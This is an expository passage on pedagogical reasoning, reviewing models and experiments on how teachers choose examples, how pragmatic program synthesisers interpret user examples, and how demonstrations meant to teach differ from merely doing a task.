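Under pedagogical sampling, a teacher chooses the example to help the learner find the rule. A teacher with "even numbers" in mind would rather show 2 than 4, because a learner who sees 4 might think of multiples of four. So if the teacher shows 4, the probability of "multiples of four" rises above 2/3. How far it rises depends on how carefully she chooses and on how she expects the learner to interpret her choice.

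### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides with one equation each:

P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d)^β

P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher, T, has a concept h in mind and tends to choose the example d that would give the learner, L, the most confidence in h. The learner applies Bayes' rule, where the likelihood for each concept is the probability that a teacher with that concept in mind would choose d. The parameter β (α in the original) works as it does in RSA. At β = 0 she is a literal teacher, who picks a true example at random. Shafto and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, so their teacher chooses each example with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in h.

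The teacher's equation has the same form as the speaker's in the rational speech act (RSA) model when words take no effort to produce. RSA usually runs the reasoning for only a step or two, whereas the teaching model repeats it until another step would change nothing, a state called a fixed point.

The two number rules show how this works. If the teacher starts out literal, a learner who sees 4 gives "even numbers" a probability of 1/3, and one who sees 2 is certain of it. A teacher of "even numbers" who knows this chooses between 4 and 2 in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so she shows 4 only a quarter of the time. A learner who expects that should be more confident that 4 means "multiples of four": 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The teacher can then take the learner's greater confidence into account, and so on:

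| Times the teacher has revised her choice | Chance that she shows 4 for "even numbers" | Learner's belief in "multiples of four" after seeing 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After n revisions, the learner's belief is (2n + 2)/(2n + 3), which tends to 1. It takes 49 revisions to reach 99%, but only two with β = 2. At the fixed point, 2 always means "even numbers" and 4 always means "multiples of four", although 4 is also an even number.

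The equations can have more than one solution. A teacher and a learner who used 2 for "multiples of four" and 4 for "even numbers" would also understand each other perfectly, and neither would have a reason to change. Starting with a literal teacher rules this out, because a literal teacher never gives a false example, and an example that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. As in RSA, the literal meaning of the evidence constrains every later step.

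### Repeated reasoning as the scaling of a table

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, put this back-and-forth in a general form. It starts from a table with a row for each example and a column for each concept, with a 1 wherever the example fits the concept:

| | Even numbers | Multiples of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the teacher's chance of choosing each example. Dividing each row of the result by its total gives the learner's belief in each concept. Alternating these two steps is called Sinkhorn scaling, and in this table it produces the sequence 2/3, 4/5, 6/7. Unequal priors change only the totals that the rows and columns must add up to.

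For a square table with equal priors, Sinkhorn and Knopp proved in 1967 that the process converges exactly when every example can be paired with a different concept that it fits. Here 2 goes with "even numbers" and 4 with "multiples of four". Adding the example 6 and the concept "square numbers" makes such a pairing impossible, because 4 is the only example that fits either "multiples of four" or "square numbers". The table then ends up alternating between two versions, one with columns that add up to 1 and one with rows that do. The learner's beliefs still settle, but a 4 leaves "multiples of four" and "square numbers" at 50% each, because reasoning about the teacher can't separate two concepts when the same single example is the only one that fits either.

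Wang and colleagues derive their results from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving something, originally a pile of earth, from one shape to another with the least work. In teaching, the quantity to minimize, in place of work, is larger the less likely the learner is to infer the concept from the example. In this framework, many earlier models are versions of one calculation that stop at different points. RSA takes one or two steps, and the 2014 model goes to the limit. A teacher can therefore misjudge how many steps ahead the learner is and still arrive at the right plan, because the limit is the same whether she starts from a learner at 2/3 or at 4/5.

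Two people rarely agree exactly on how likely each concept is or how well each example fits it. Wang and colleagues prove that small differences in these judgments lead to small differences in the limit, as long as both limits exist. They also ran simulations with random tables of 100 examples and 100 concepts and altered 3% of the entries for one party only. Communication suffered less when both parties reasoned to the limit than when they stopped after one step.

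Even a small allowance for teacher error can noticeably change the learner's conclusion. If the learner in the number game allows a 1% chance that a teacher of "multiples of four" will show 2 by mistake, its final belief in "multiples of four" after seeing 4 is about 91% instead of 100%.

The tolerance also shrinks when the teacher and learner rely on slight differences. Wang and colleagues model this by raising every entry in the table to a power λ before scaling. For example, with two signals and two concepts, the teacher might think the first signal fits the first concept slightly better than the second, by 51 to 49, while the learner thinks the reverse. With λ = 1, the learner does about as well as by guessing, and would do hardly better if they agreed. With a very large λ, the learner is wrong every time, though it would be right every time if they agreed.

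These results apply when the teacher and learner disagree about the table or the priors but both carry cooperative reasoning to its limit. The learner has no such protection when the teacher is literal and shows 4 for "even numbers" half the time. When this teacher shows 4, a learner who has reasoned to the limit will be certain of the wrong rule.

### How well people fit the model

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In one, 73 students at the University of Louisville played a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, marking points inside or outside the rectangle to help someone else find it. With two points to place, they put 87% of their inside points in corners, after allowing for area, and 97% of their outside points close to the edge. A literal teacher would have spread the points evenly.

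Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew rectangles with those points near the corners. The 29 students in the control group chose their own points to ask about, and their rectangles showed no such pattern. The comparison is not ideal because the groups saw different points as well as holding different beliefs about who chose them.

The next experiment separated the two. Its concept was a category of 27 "widgets", boxes that each contained a line 8 to 22 mm long, with most lengths near the middle of that range. When 28 people at Berkeley each picked three widgets to teach the category, nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Random draws would mostly give three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely various new lines were to be widgets. Some saw a teacher's choices and others saw random draws.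 Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the widgets and told the rest that the widgets had been drawn at random.

People generalised less widely when they thought a teacher had chosen the examples. This makes sense because a teacher would include the extremes, whereas three random widgets would probably miss them. As the model predicted, people generalised most widely when they saw a teacher's choices but thought they were random, and least widely when they saw random draws but thought a teacher had chosen them. This experiment provides the clearest evidence of the three because it varied people's beliefs about the source independently of the examples.

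The last experiment, with 86 Louisville students, was about cause and effect. Three variables could be on or off, and turning one on might turn on others. To show how the variables were connected, teachers turned on two of them, one after the other, or the same one twice. The correlation between their choices and the model's predictions was between 0.94 and 0.97. For learners, the evidence alone sometimes left the answer open. Suppose the teacher turns on A twice, and B and C come on both times. A might cause both, or A might cause B and B cause C. But a teacher teaching the chain would have turned on A and then B, to show that B affects C. Turning on A twice therefore suggests that A causes both.

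Learners who thought they had a teacher favoured that answer, but the control group did not. In a second ambiguous case, the control group also favoured the predicted answer. Across both cases, learners who had taught first showed a reliably stronger preference than the control group. Among those who had not taught first, the preference was only marginally stronger than the control group's (p = 0.054).

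In the rectangle game too, teaching first affected how people learned. Across the two experiments, people who had taught showed all seven of the effects the researchers looked for in learners, while people who had only learned showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that former teachers remember which examples they would have used and so don't have to work through the recursion. There was a similar imbalance in the word games, where speakers chose informative words but listeners inferred too little from those choices. People may therefore be better at choosing helpful examples than at interpreting them, which would help a machine that learns from a human teacher.

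Helpful examples can lie far from a concept's boundary. In a 1997 study, Avrahami and colleagues asked people to teach categories whose borderline members were hard to tell apart, and the teachers preferred clear cases. When Shafto and colleagues let the learner in their model make perceptual errors, the model predicted the same preference. A machine designed on the assumption that every teacher marks the boundary would misinterpret those lessons.

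### What children conclude from an incomplete lesson

If a good teacher shows everything that matters, whatever she leaves out probably isn't there. Listeners reason the same way when they take "some" to imply "not all", and the inference can mislead. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested it on 85 preschool children at a science museum. They used coloured pipes to build a toy that had four hidden functions. Pulling a tube made it squeak, and a child who explored could also find a light, some musical notes and a mirror that reversed the child's face.

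An adult told one group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. She gave a second group the same lesson but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her apparently discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

| What the child saw | Children | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
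|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 25 | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 20 | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 20 | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson spent 68% of their time on the squeaking tube, against 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because the adult used the same words and the same friendly manner, so neither can explain why the full lesson limited play. But she might have had more to show when she was interrupted, so her silence about other functions was weak evidence that there were none. The adult who found the squeak by accident could not have shown functions she did not know about.

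A second experiment, with 64 children, varied whom the adult was teaching. Children who overheard her teach another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teach their own parent found 1.31, and those who saw her squeak the toy for her own pleasure found 1.00. The model predicts this if children assume that a lesson for another child suits what they themselves know but that a lesson for an adult may not. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that children may instead have paid less attention to a lesson given to a parent, although these children learned the squeak equally well.

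The children's inference was reasonable, and it was wrong only because the adult had deliberately left out some of the functions. If she had shown all four, they would have had little left to find. How much learners miss by assuming a teacher has shown them everything depends on how much she knows and how much time she has, and even an expert can't demonstrate what nobody has discovered yet.

Older children can notice when a teacher has left something out. *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) found that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher lower if the toy had functions she hadn't shown, even though the demonstration was the same. Six-year-olds also explored a toy more widely if the teacher had left things out before. In terms of the model, they had lowered their estimate of how helpfully the teacher chose what to show.

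Younger children need more help to notice that a teacher has left something out. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children rate two teachers, one who showed everything and one who didn't. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds, as a group, told the teachers apart in either order. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only when they had seen the teacher who showed everything first. Bonawitz and colleagues' preschoolers were about that age, so children may rely on a teacher to show everything before they can easily recognise one who doesn't.

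### Learners with too many concepts to list

Sinkhorn scaling needs a table of all the concepts and examples. A neural network's "concept" is its parameters, a long list of numbers that can each take any value, so no table could hold every concept. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed a method that compares only a few examples at a time.

At each step, the teacher and the learner have the same small batch of examples, typically 20. The learner reports its current prediction for each, and the teacher picks the one that she estimates will bring the learner closest to the right parameters. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on the chosen example and ignores the other 19. The teacher-aware learner also asks which parameters would have made the teacher choose that example over the rest. Its update is:

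new ν = ν − η × g(chosen) − 2βη² × [g(chosen) − average g]

Here ν stands for the parameters and η for the size of the learning step. The gradient g is the direction in which the error on an example grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The average covers the whole batch and gives more weight to examples the teacher was more likely to choose. The last term is the pragmatic part, and it disappears when β = 0, leaving the ordinary method.

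Yuan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as the ordinary one. One of the proof's assumptions is that the chosen example is more useful than the runner-up. They tested the method with programs as teachers on several tasks, including predicting numbers, classifying images (where the lesson covered only the network's last layer) and inferring rewards on a map. The teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, and by then the ordinary learner had made only limited progress in most tasks. The teacher-aware learner kept an advantage even when it could compare the chosen example with only one of the others.

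Some of that lead may come from larger steps. Yuan and colleagues used η = 0.001 for every learner and values of β around 10,000. These settings give the comparison about 20 times the weight of the chosen example's own gradient. A fairer test would also have tried a larger η for the ordinary learner.

They then had people do the teaching. Each participant saw a map of 25 coloured tiles, where red was good, blue was bad and white was neutral, and had to teach a program these values. At each step, they chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to move from one tile. Everyone taught both kinds of learner. The teacher-aware learner came closer to the true values on every map, although it treated people's choices as if the programmed teacher had made them. It did less well with people than with that teacher, as would be expected if people chose less consistently. When a program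 picked the arrows at random, teacher-awareness gave no advantage, because there was no reasoning behind the choices to infer. Larger steps alone therefore can't explain why the teacher-aware learner did better with human teachers.

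## Writing programs from a user's chosen examples

People can also teach a computer by example. Someone with a spreadsheet column of full names types "G" beside "Gordon Freeman". FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, finds a program that takes the first letter of the first word, then runs that program on the rest of the column. Computer scientists call this programming by example, and call software that finds the program a synthesiser.

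Many programs fit any small set of examples. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, imagine a user who gives the example of turning "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". A program that prints "Mr Feynman" for every input fits this example. A literal synthesiser checks only whether a program reproduces the examples, so it has no basis for choosing the program the user wants over this one.

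Designers usually add their own preference, such as a penalty for fixed text. One system with that penalty took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so its program turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Other designers leave the decision to the user. As *ValiAssist* (2026) explains, FlashFill ranks the programs that fit, while Wrangler shows previews. Pu and colleagues instead derived a preference from the examples, by asking why a user who wanted a given program would have chosen them.

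### How the choice of example breaks a tie

The calculation is the one from RSA, with programs in place of objects and examples in place of words. A small case comes from regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Suppose a user has one of three patterns in mind:

- A: one or more 0s, then exactly one 1
- B: exactly two 0s, then one or more 1s
- C: one or more 0s, then any number of 1s, including none

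She can show the synthesiser one of three matching strings. For each pattern, the table gives the literal synthesiser's probability and then the pragmatic synthesiser's, with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Her example | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 50% → 69% | 0 | 50% → 31% |
| 001 | 33% → 25% | 33% → 63% | 33% → 11% |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 100% → 100% |

The string 01 fits both A and C, so the literal synthesiser has to guess. A user who wanted C could show 00, which fits nothing else, and would show 01 with probability only 3/11. A user who wanted A could show only 01 or 001, and would show 01 with probability 3/5. The odds are therefore 11 to 5 in favour of A.

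The pragmatic synthesiser's best guess differs for each string, so a user can convey any of the three patterns with a single example. With the literal synthesiser, she can do that only for pattern C.

### Drawing patterns with a few symbols

Pu and colleagues tested the idea on programs that draw patterns of coloured chickens and pigs, and plain pebbles, on a 7 × 7 grid. There were 17,976 patterns and 343 possible examples, each a single symbol in one square. Users could give several examples, so the model speaker chose them one at a time, taking into account which programs the earlier examples had ruled out.

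The resulting preferences can be slight. In a simpler game from the same paper, a user describes a line segment on a row of four squares by marking the two middle squares as covered. Four segments fit these marks, and the literal synthesiser gives each a probability of 25%. The pragmatic synthesiser gives 31% to the segment that covers only the two middle squares, and between 19% and 28% to each longer one. The synthesiser shows the user only its best guess, so this small lead is enough for it to show the shortest segment.

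In the user study, 48 people recruited through Mechanical Turk described ten patterns to each of two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic. They placed symbols one by one and saw the robot's guess after each one. On average, they needed 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found it easier to work with.

In simulations where the model speaker chose the symbols, the literal and pragmatic robots needed about the same number, with no significant difference. People did significantly worse than the model speaker with the literal robot, but about as well with the pragmatic one. Pu and colleagues concluded that people naturally assume a pragmatic listener. They may be right, but the model speaker could also check each symbol against all 17,976 patterns, which people could not do. Either way, the pragmatic robot made up for information that people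 left out.

A robot with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols did nearly as well as the pragmatic robot. It needed 3.8 symbols on average when the model speaker chose the examples, while the pragmatic robot needed 3.3. The pragmatic method has the advantage that nobody had to write the preference.

### Regular expressions with real users

In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) used 350 regular expressions over the digits 0 and 1. Each of 30 participants tried to convey four of these expressions to both a literal and a pragmatic synthesiser. Half the participants could give only matching strings, and the other half could also give non-matching ones.

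| Examples allowed | Literal synthesiser | Pragmatic synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 tasks | 57 of 60 tasks |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 tasks | 59 of 60 tasks |

With non-matching strings, the literal synthesiser succeeded as often as the pragmatic one, but users said that these counterexamples took more thought. Across the study, the median task took five examples with the literal synthesiser and two with the pragmatic one.

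Five participants blamed themselves when the literal synthesiser kept guessing wrong, with one asking, "Am I doing something wrong?" All five conveyed the same expression successfully to the pragmatic synthesiser. Six people wanted to give the literal synthesiser an example again, in one case for emphasis. Repeating an example gives a literal synthesiser no new information because it has already checked that string, though a human listener might wonder why the speaker had repeated it.

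The literal synthesiser was a weak baseline, however, because it chose at random among the expressions that fitted the examples. Vaithilingam and colleagues couldn't use the common rule of preferring the shortest program, since the shortest expression here matches every string of 0s and 1s. The study therefore shows that pragmatic inference beats random choice, but a synthesiser with a carefully designed ranking would be a stronger baseline.

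### Replacing the table with a single list

Exact pragmatic inference is slow. To interpret one example, a simple implementation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of programs, which is over 100 billion for the grid patterns. The 2020 system saved time by storing in advance which programs fitted which examples, but this would not be enough for a realistic programming language.

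*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) replaces the calculation with a single ranked list of all the programs. A fast literal synthesiser finds programs that fit the examples, and the system returns the highest-ranked one.

They proved that such a list can reproduce the order exactly when the user gives a single example. Each step of the reasoning multiplies whole rows or columns of the table by some number, as in Sinkhorn scaling. Multiplying a row changes the score of every program that fits that example by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Only the column factors affect the order, and they are the same whichever example the user gives. In the game with three patterns, the list is B, A, C. Pattern C comes last because a user who meant C could have given 00, a perfect example.

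After one example, a system that reasons about the user can therefore make the same choice as one that reads down a fixed list. Pragmatic inference then amounts to a preference among programs, like those that designers write by hand, but derived from the table. With several examples, the exact method may rank one program above another after some sets of examples and below it after others, in which case no single list can reproduce both orders.

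To build a list for that case, the researchers simulated conversations between a model speaker and the exact pragmatic synthesiser. They started from a random list and kept swapping pairs of programs that were in the wrong order until the number of swaps levelled off. As an alternative, they trained a small neural network to score each program. Both versions ran more than 100 times faster than the exact method.

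Eight people then tried the swapped list on 3,500 regular expressions, too many for the exact method to handle while a user waits. They succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 66% using a literal synthesiser. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own institution, but the result agrees with the earlier study.

### Training a network on well-chosen examples

Building the list still requires doing the slow calculation first. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) avoided that calculation with a method called PraX, described in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*. They began with two neural networks trained on random examples: a speaker that proposes examples for a program and a listener that proposes programs for examples.

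For each training program, the speaker network suggests some examples and the listener network suggests some rival programs. RSA then picks the most informative example from the small table of these examples and programs. PraX repeats this to build up a set of examples, trains both networks on the results, and starts another round. The finished synthesiser has learned from examples that a helpful user might choose, but it doesn't reason about the user when it runs.

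In one test, the user wanted a 4 followed by two or more As. The network trained on random examples guessed "one or more As", which also fitted the user's examples. PraX guessed correctly, as expected if people who want to allow a single A usually include an example with just one.

Eleven people tried the synthesisers on expressions modelled on requests from programming forums, giving up to ten examples for each expression. PraX found the right expression 66% of the time, and the network trained on random examples 43%. A third network, trained further on 400 sets of examples written by people, reached 59%. PraX's lead over the third network is within the margin of error, but PraX used human examples only to choose which version of the network to keep.

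### The system's inference or the user's learning

In all these studies, users saw the system's guess after each example, so they could learn what worked. In the grid study, people said they marked the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot and let it fill in the rest. With the literal robot, they put pebbles around the outside to show where the pattern stopped. In the 2023 study, people who could give both matching and non-matching strings began with three matching ones in 80% of tasks with the pragmatic synthesiser and 48% with the literal one. Users adapted to both systems, but the pragmatic one let them keep giving the examples they found easier.

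The grid study gives some idea of how much this learning contributed. According to its regression, people needed about 8.3 symbols for their first pattern with the literal robot and 6.0 with the pragmatic one. By the tenth pattern, they needed 7.9 and 4.7. The gap grew from 2.3 symbols to 3.2, so most of the advantage was there from the first pattern. The difference in learning rates fell just short of statistical significance.

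Testing every system on the same examples separates the two effects better. In the 2024 paper, Pu and colleagues ran each system on the examples people had given in the two earlier studies. The table shows how often each system found the right program.

| Examples people had given to | Literal | Swapped list | Scoring network | Exact pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the literal system, grid patterns | 64% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
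| the pragmatic system, grid patterns | 15% | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| the literal system, regular expressions | 28% | 82% | 35% | 88% |
| the pragmatic system, regular expressions | 13% | 68% | 28% | 82% |

The rows with examples meant for the literal system are the most useful because they compare the systems on the same examples. Although those users had been adapting to the literal system, the exact pragmatic system found the intended program more often, by 11 percentage points for grid patterns and 60 for regular expressions. This gain must come from the pragmatic system's inference.

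The other two rows exaggerate the gap, since people stopped giving examples once the pragmatic system had guessed correctly. But they suggest that adaptation helped with the grid, where the exact pragmatic system did better with examples meant for it (92%) than with examples meant for the literal system (75%). The results for regular expressions show no such benefit.

So inference seems to provide most of the gain, and users add to it by adapting when they can see the system's guesses. Pu and colleagues regarded this adaptation as an advantage in 2020, because a system that people quickly learn to use needs no training data from them. The adaptation also means that these results may not hold for a system that shows its guesses only after the lesson.

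### Asking the user instead

These user studies, from 2020 to 2024, used small sets of programs. Language models can now propose programs in ordinary programming languages, but *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) cites findings that they are poor at programming by example unless trained on similar problems. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) applies an RSA-inspired comparison to programs a language model wrote from plain-language instructions.

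Other recent systems resolve the ambiguity by asking the user questions. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) have a language model propose many Python programs, then ask for the output on the input that should best distinguish them. On a benchmark of 1,114 functions, this method was more accurate than letting the language model choose its own questions for five of six models, by up to 22 percentage points, and less accurate for the sixth. The best accuracy was only about 42%, partly because the models were too confident in their first proposals. The answers came from running the hidden function, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with the questions.

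An answer to such a question carries no implicature of the kind the pragmatic synthesiser uses, because the user did not choose the input. Chan and Cotterell's system discards the programs that give a different output, as a learner does under weak sampling. In the game with three patterns, it could ask whether 00 matches and, if not, whether 01 does. It would then be certain after at most two questions, whereas a pragmatic synthesiser is 69% sure after seeing the single example 01. The methods could also be combined, since a synthesiser could still draw implicatures from a few examples that the user chose before the questions began.

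## Demonstrations meant to teach

Someone who types examples for a program synthesiser does so only to teach it, whereas a demonstration usually also serves a practical purpose. A cook who shows a beginner how to prepare a chicken is also making a meal, so the beginner has to work out which actions are for the meal and which are for the lesson. If the cook washes her hands slowly and in full view after handling the raw meat, the chicken tastes no better, but the beginner learns that raw meat mustn't touch other food.

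*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Ho and colleagues modeled a demonstrator who is teaching, and tested whether people behave like the model.

### From doing to showing

The model consists of three probability distributions, each built from the one before. The first describes a person who is only doing the task:

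P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

Here s is the current state, R is the reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible. This is noisily rational choice with 1/λ in place of β, so a small λ describes a careful person. The probability of a whole path j is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

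The second distribution describes an observer who applies Bayes' rule to what he sees, on the assumption that the person is only doing the task:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

The third describes a person who picks her path for the sake of that observer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The parameter α sets how reliably she picks the most informative path, as β did for the teacher who chose examples. A person could wander indefinitely, so two more settings keep the list of paths finite. The setting l_max limits the length of a path, and p_min removes any path that a person who was only doing the task would almost never take, whatever the reward function.

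A proof in the paper's appendix uses a grid three squares wide and two high, which can also serve as an example here. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row and wants to reach either the top left or the top right corner. She can reach each corner in two steps, going up either the outside column or the middle one. Suppose she picks at random between equally good moves, makes the wrong move one time in ten, and never goes back down. If her goal is on the left, she takes each of the two correct routes with probability 0.45 × 0.9, or about 41%.

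Someone whose goal is on the right might also go up the middle and then turn left by mistake, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1, or 4.5%. She has only a 1% chance of reaching the left corner by the outside, because that takes two mistakes. An observer who sees the outside route is therefore 98% sure that the goal is on the left, while one who sees the middle route is only 90% sure.

A person who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route. A person who is showing it has almost no preference when α = 1, taking the outside route 49% of the time and the middle route 45%. When α = 20, she takes the outside route 83% of the time. The remaining 6% at α = 1 is the chance that she walks to the wrong corner, which is possible because the third formula contains no reward for completing the task. Her only aim is to inform the observer, and she can take a path of any length up to l_max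 to do so.

### Two experiments with people

For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and dropped one because of missing data. Participants first searched a grid for a reward at one of three places, marked %, & and #. The researchers then told them where the reward was. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the showing group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

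A person could reach & by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first would also make sense for someone heading to #, so the model predicts that people who are showing will go up first. People had a similar choice for %. For each of the goals & and %, the showing group took the route that better revealed the goal in an average of 1.82 rounds out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

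The partner would have seen where the demonstrator ended up whichever route she took, so her choice of route added very little information. It would matter more to someone trying to guess the goal before she arrived. Roboticists apply the same idea to a robot's movements. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) contrasts predictable motion, which suits a person who already knows the goal, with legible motion, which exaggerates the direction so that an onlooker can guess the goal early.

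The model predicted no difference between the groups for #, but the showing group changed direction more than once in 0.83 rounds on average, compared with 0.26 for the doing group. Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the paths, and they suggest that people swerved to make it clearer that they were then heading straight for the goal. If so, people sometimes signal in ways the model doesn't include.

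The second experiment was about a rule that the observer could use elsewhere. Each round ended at a yellow tile worth 10 points, and white tiles were worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. All the participants knew which colours were safe. The 29 people in the showing group also knew that someone else would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. Another 29 people just did the task.

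An observer learns little about a colour that an efficient route misses, since that colour may be dangerous or just out of the way. To make up for this, the showing group took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have done, and went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours. They returned to squares they had visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the doing group. After reaching their first coloured tile, they spent 87% of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the doing group. Both groups won about the same number of points because walking on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would give up to teach.

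The showing model fitted the showing group better than a model of a person only doing the task, even when Ho and colleagues let that person behave very randomly. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain the loops. However, the best value of α for the showing group ranged from 1 to 20 across the eight reward functions, so the model captures what people do when they teach better than it captures how consistently they do it.

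### What an ordinary algorithm gained

A learner might benefit from such demonstrations without knowing that they are lessons. Ho and colleagues tested this with maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that searches for the reward function under which the observed moves are most probable and takes no account of teaching. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's, and the same held for paths that the two models generated. They plot the improvement but give no number or statistical test for it, so its size remains unclear.

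They also helped the algorithm by not letting it assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it could have explained a loop over orange and purple tiles by concluding that the person enjoyed walking on them. A literal learner may do well with a pedagogic teacher when it only has to learn what to avoid, but be badly misled when it also has to learn what people like. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed the tile data to study learners who are wrong about whether someone is teaching them.

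### Planning for the world and for the observer

A real teacher has to weigh the lesson against its cost. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, added this to the model, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed it further. They separate instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who ties his daughter's shoes to teach her wants the shoes tied, and he also wants her to learn how. Each step of such a demonstration is worth

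reward for the step + κ × (b′ − b)

where b is the observer's belief in the truth before the step, b′ is the belief after it, and κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. With κ = 0 she is only doing the task. With κ = 10, a detour that costs 2 points is worth taking if it raises the observer's belief by more than 20 percentage points. The demonstrator plans ahead, keeping track of both her position and what the observer believes by now. Over a whole path the changes in belief add up to the difference between the first belief and the last, so a loop that was worth walking once is worth little when the observer is already convinced. The model can also describe someone who wants to hide what she is doing, if she values a fall in the observer's belief.

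This account also explains how an action can have a meaning. The rational speech act model starts from the literal meanings of words, but actions such as walking across a grid have no conventional meaning. Ho and colleagues start instead from what a person would do if she only wanted to get the task done. The literal observer assumes that every action is chosen for that purpose alone, the demonstrator plans with this observer in mind, and a pragmatic observer takes her planning into account.

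When they fitted the new model to the tile data, the term for the observer's belief greatly improved the fit for the showing group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but did not significantly improve it for the doing group (p = 0.15).

In a new experiment with 80 people, participants lost points for the moves they used to teach. Each step on the grid lost them 1 point and each red tile 10. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a person over the next square, which strong jumpers did three times in four and weak ones one time in four. The showing group had to convey whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on their partner's answer.

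A teacher can show her partner that the jumpers are strong by jumping repeatedly and letting the partner count the results, or by trying to jump over a red tile. If the partner considers only the result, a failed jump favours "weak" by 3 to 1. But someone who knew the jumpers were weak would be unlikely to risk the jump, so the attempt is evidence that they are strong. The risk makes sense only if the partner will think about why the teacher took it.

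Ho and colleagues compared a demonstrator who expects her partner to think about her intentions as well as results with one who expects him only to count results. Both jump more often than someone who is just doing the task, but only the first takes more risky jumps. People in the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than people in the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. They seem to have expected their partners to consider their intentions too. This time, the term for the observer's belief also improved the fit for people who were only doing the task, though far less than for those showing it, so the two groups were not perfectly distinct.

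### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 tile demonstrations to new people and asked them which colours were safe. They told some of these observers that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe and dangerous colours. They told the others only that they would see a partner's demonstration.

Demonstrations from the showing group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5. Knowing about the teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14, which was only just statistically significant. For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, these factors would raise accuracy to about 82% and 77%, respectively. Observers who knew about the teaching were also 3.6 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

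The knowledge helped about equally whether or not the demonstrator had been teaching. It is therefore hard to say how much of this small benefit came from reasoning about the teacher, since the instruction may just have made people watch more closely. In the jumper task, 320 new observers had 2.31 times the odds of a correct answer when the demonstrator had been showing, and knowing about it made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues point out that this task had only two possible answers, compared with eight combinations of colours, so the demonstrations may have left little to infer.

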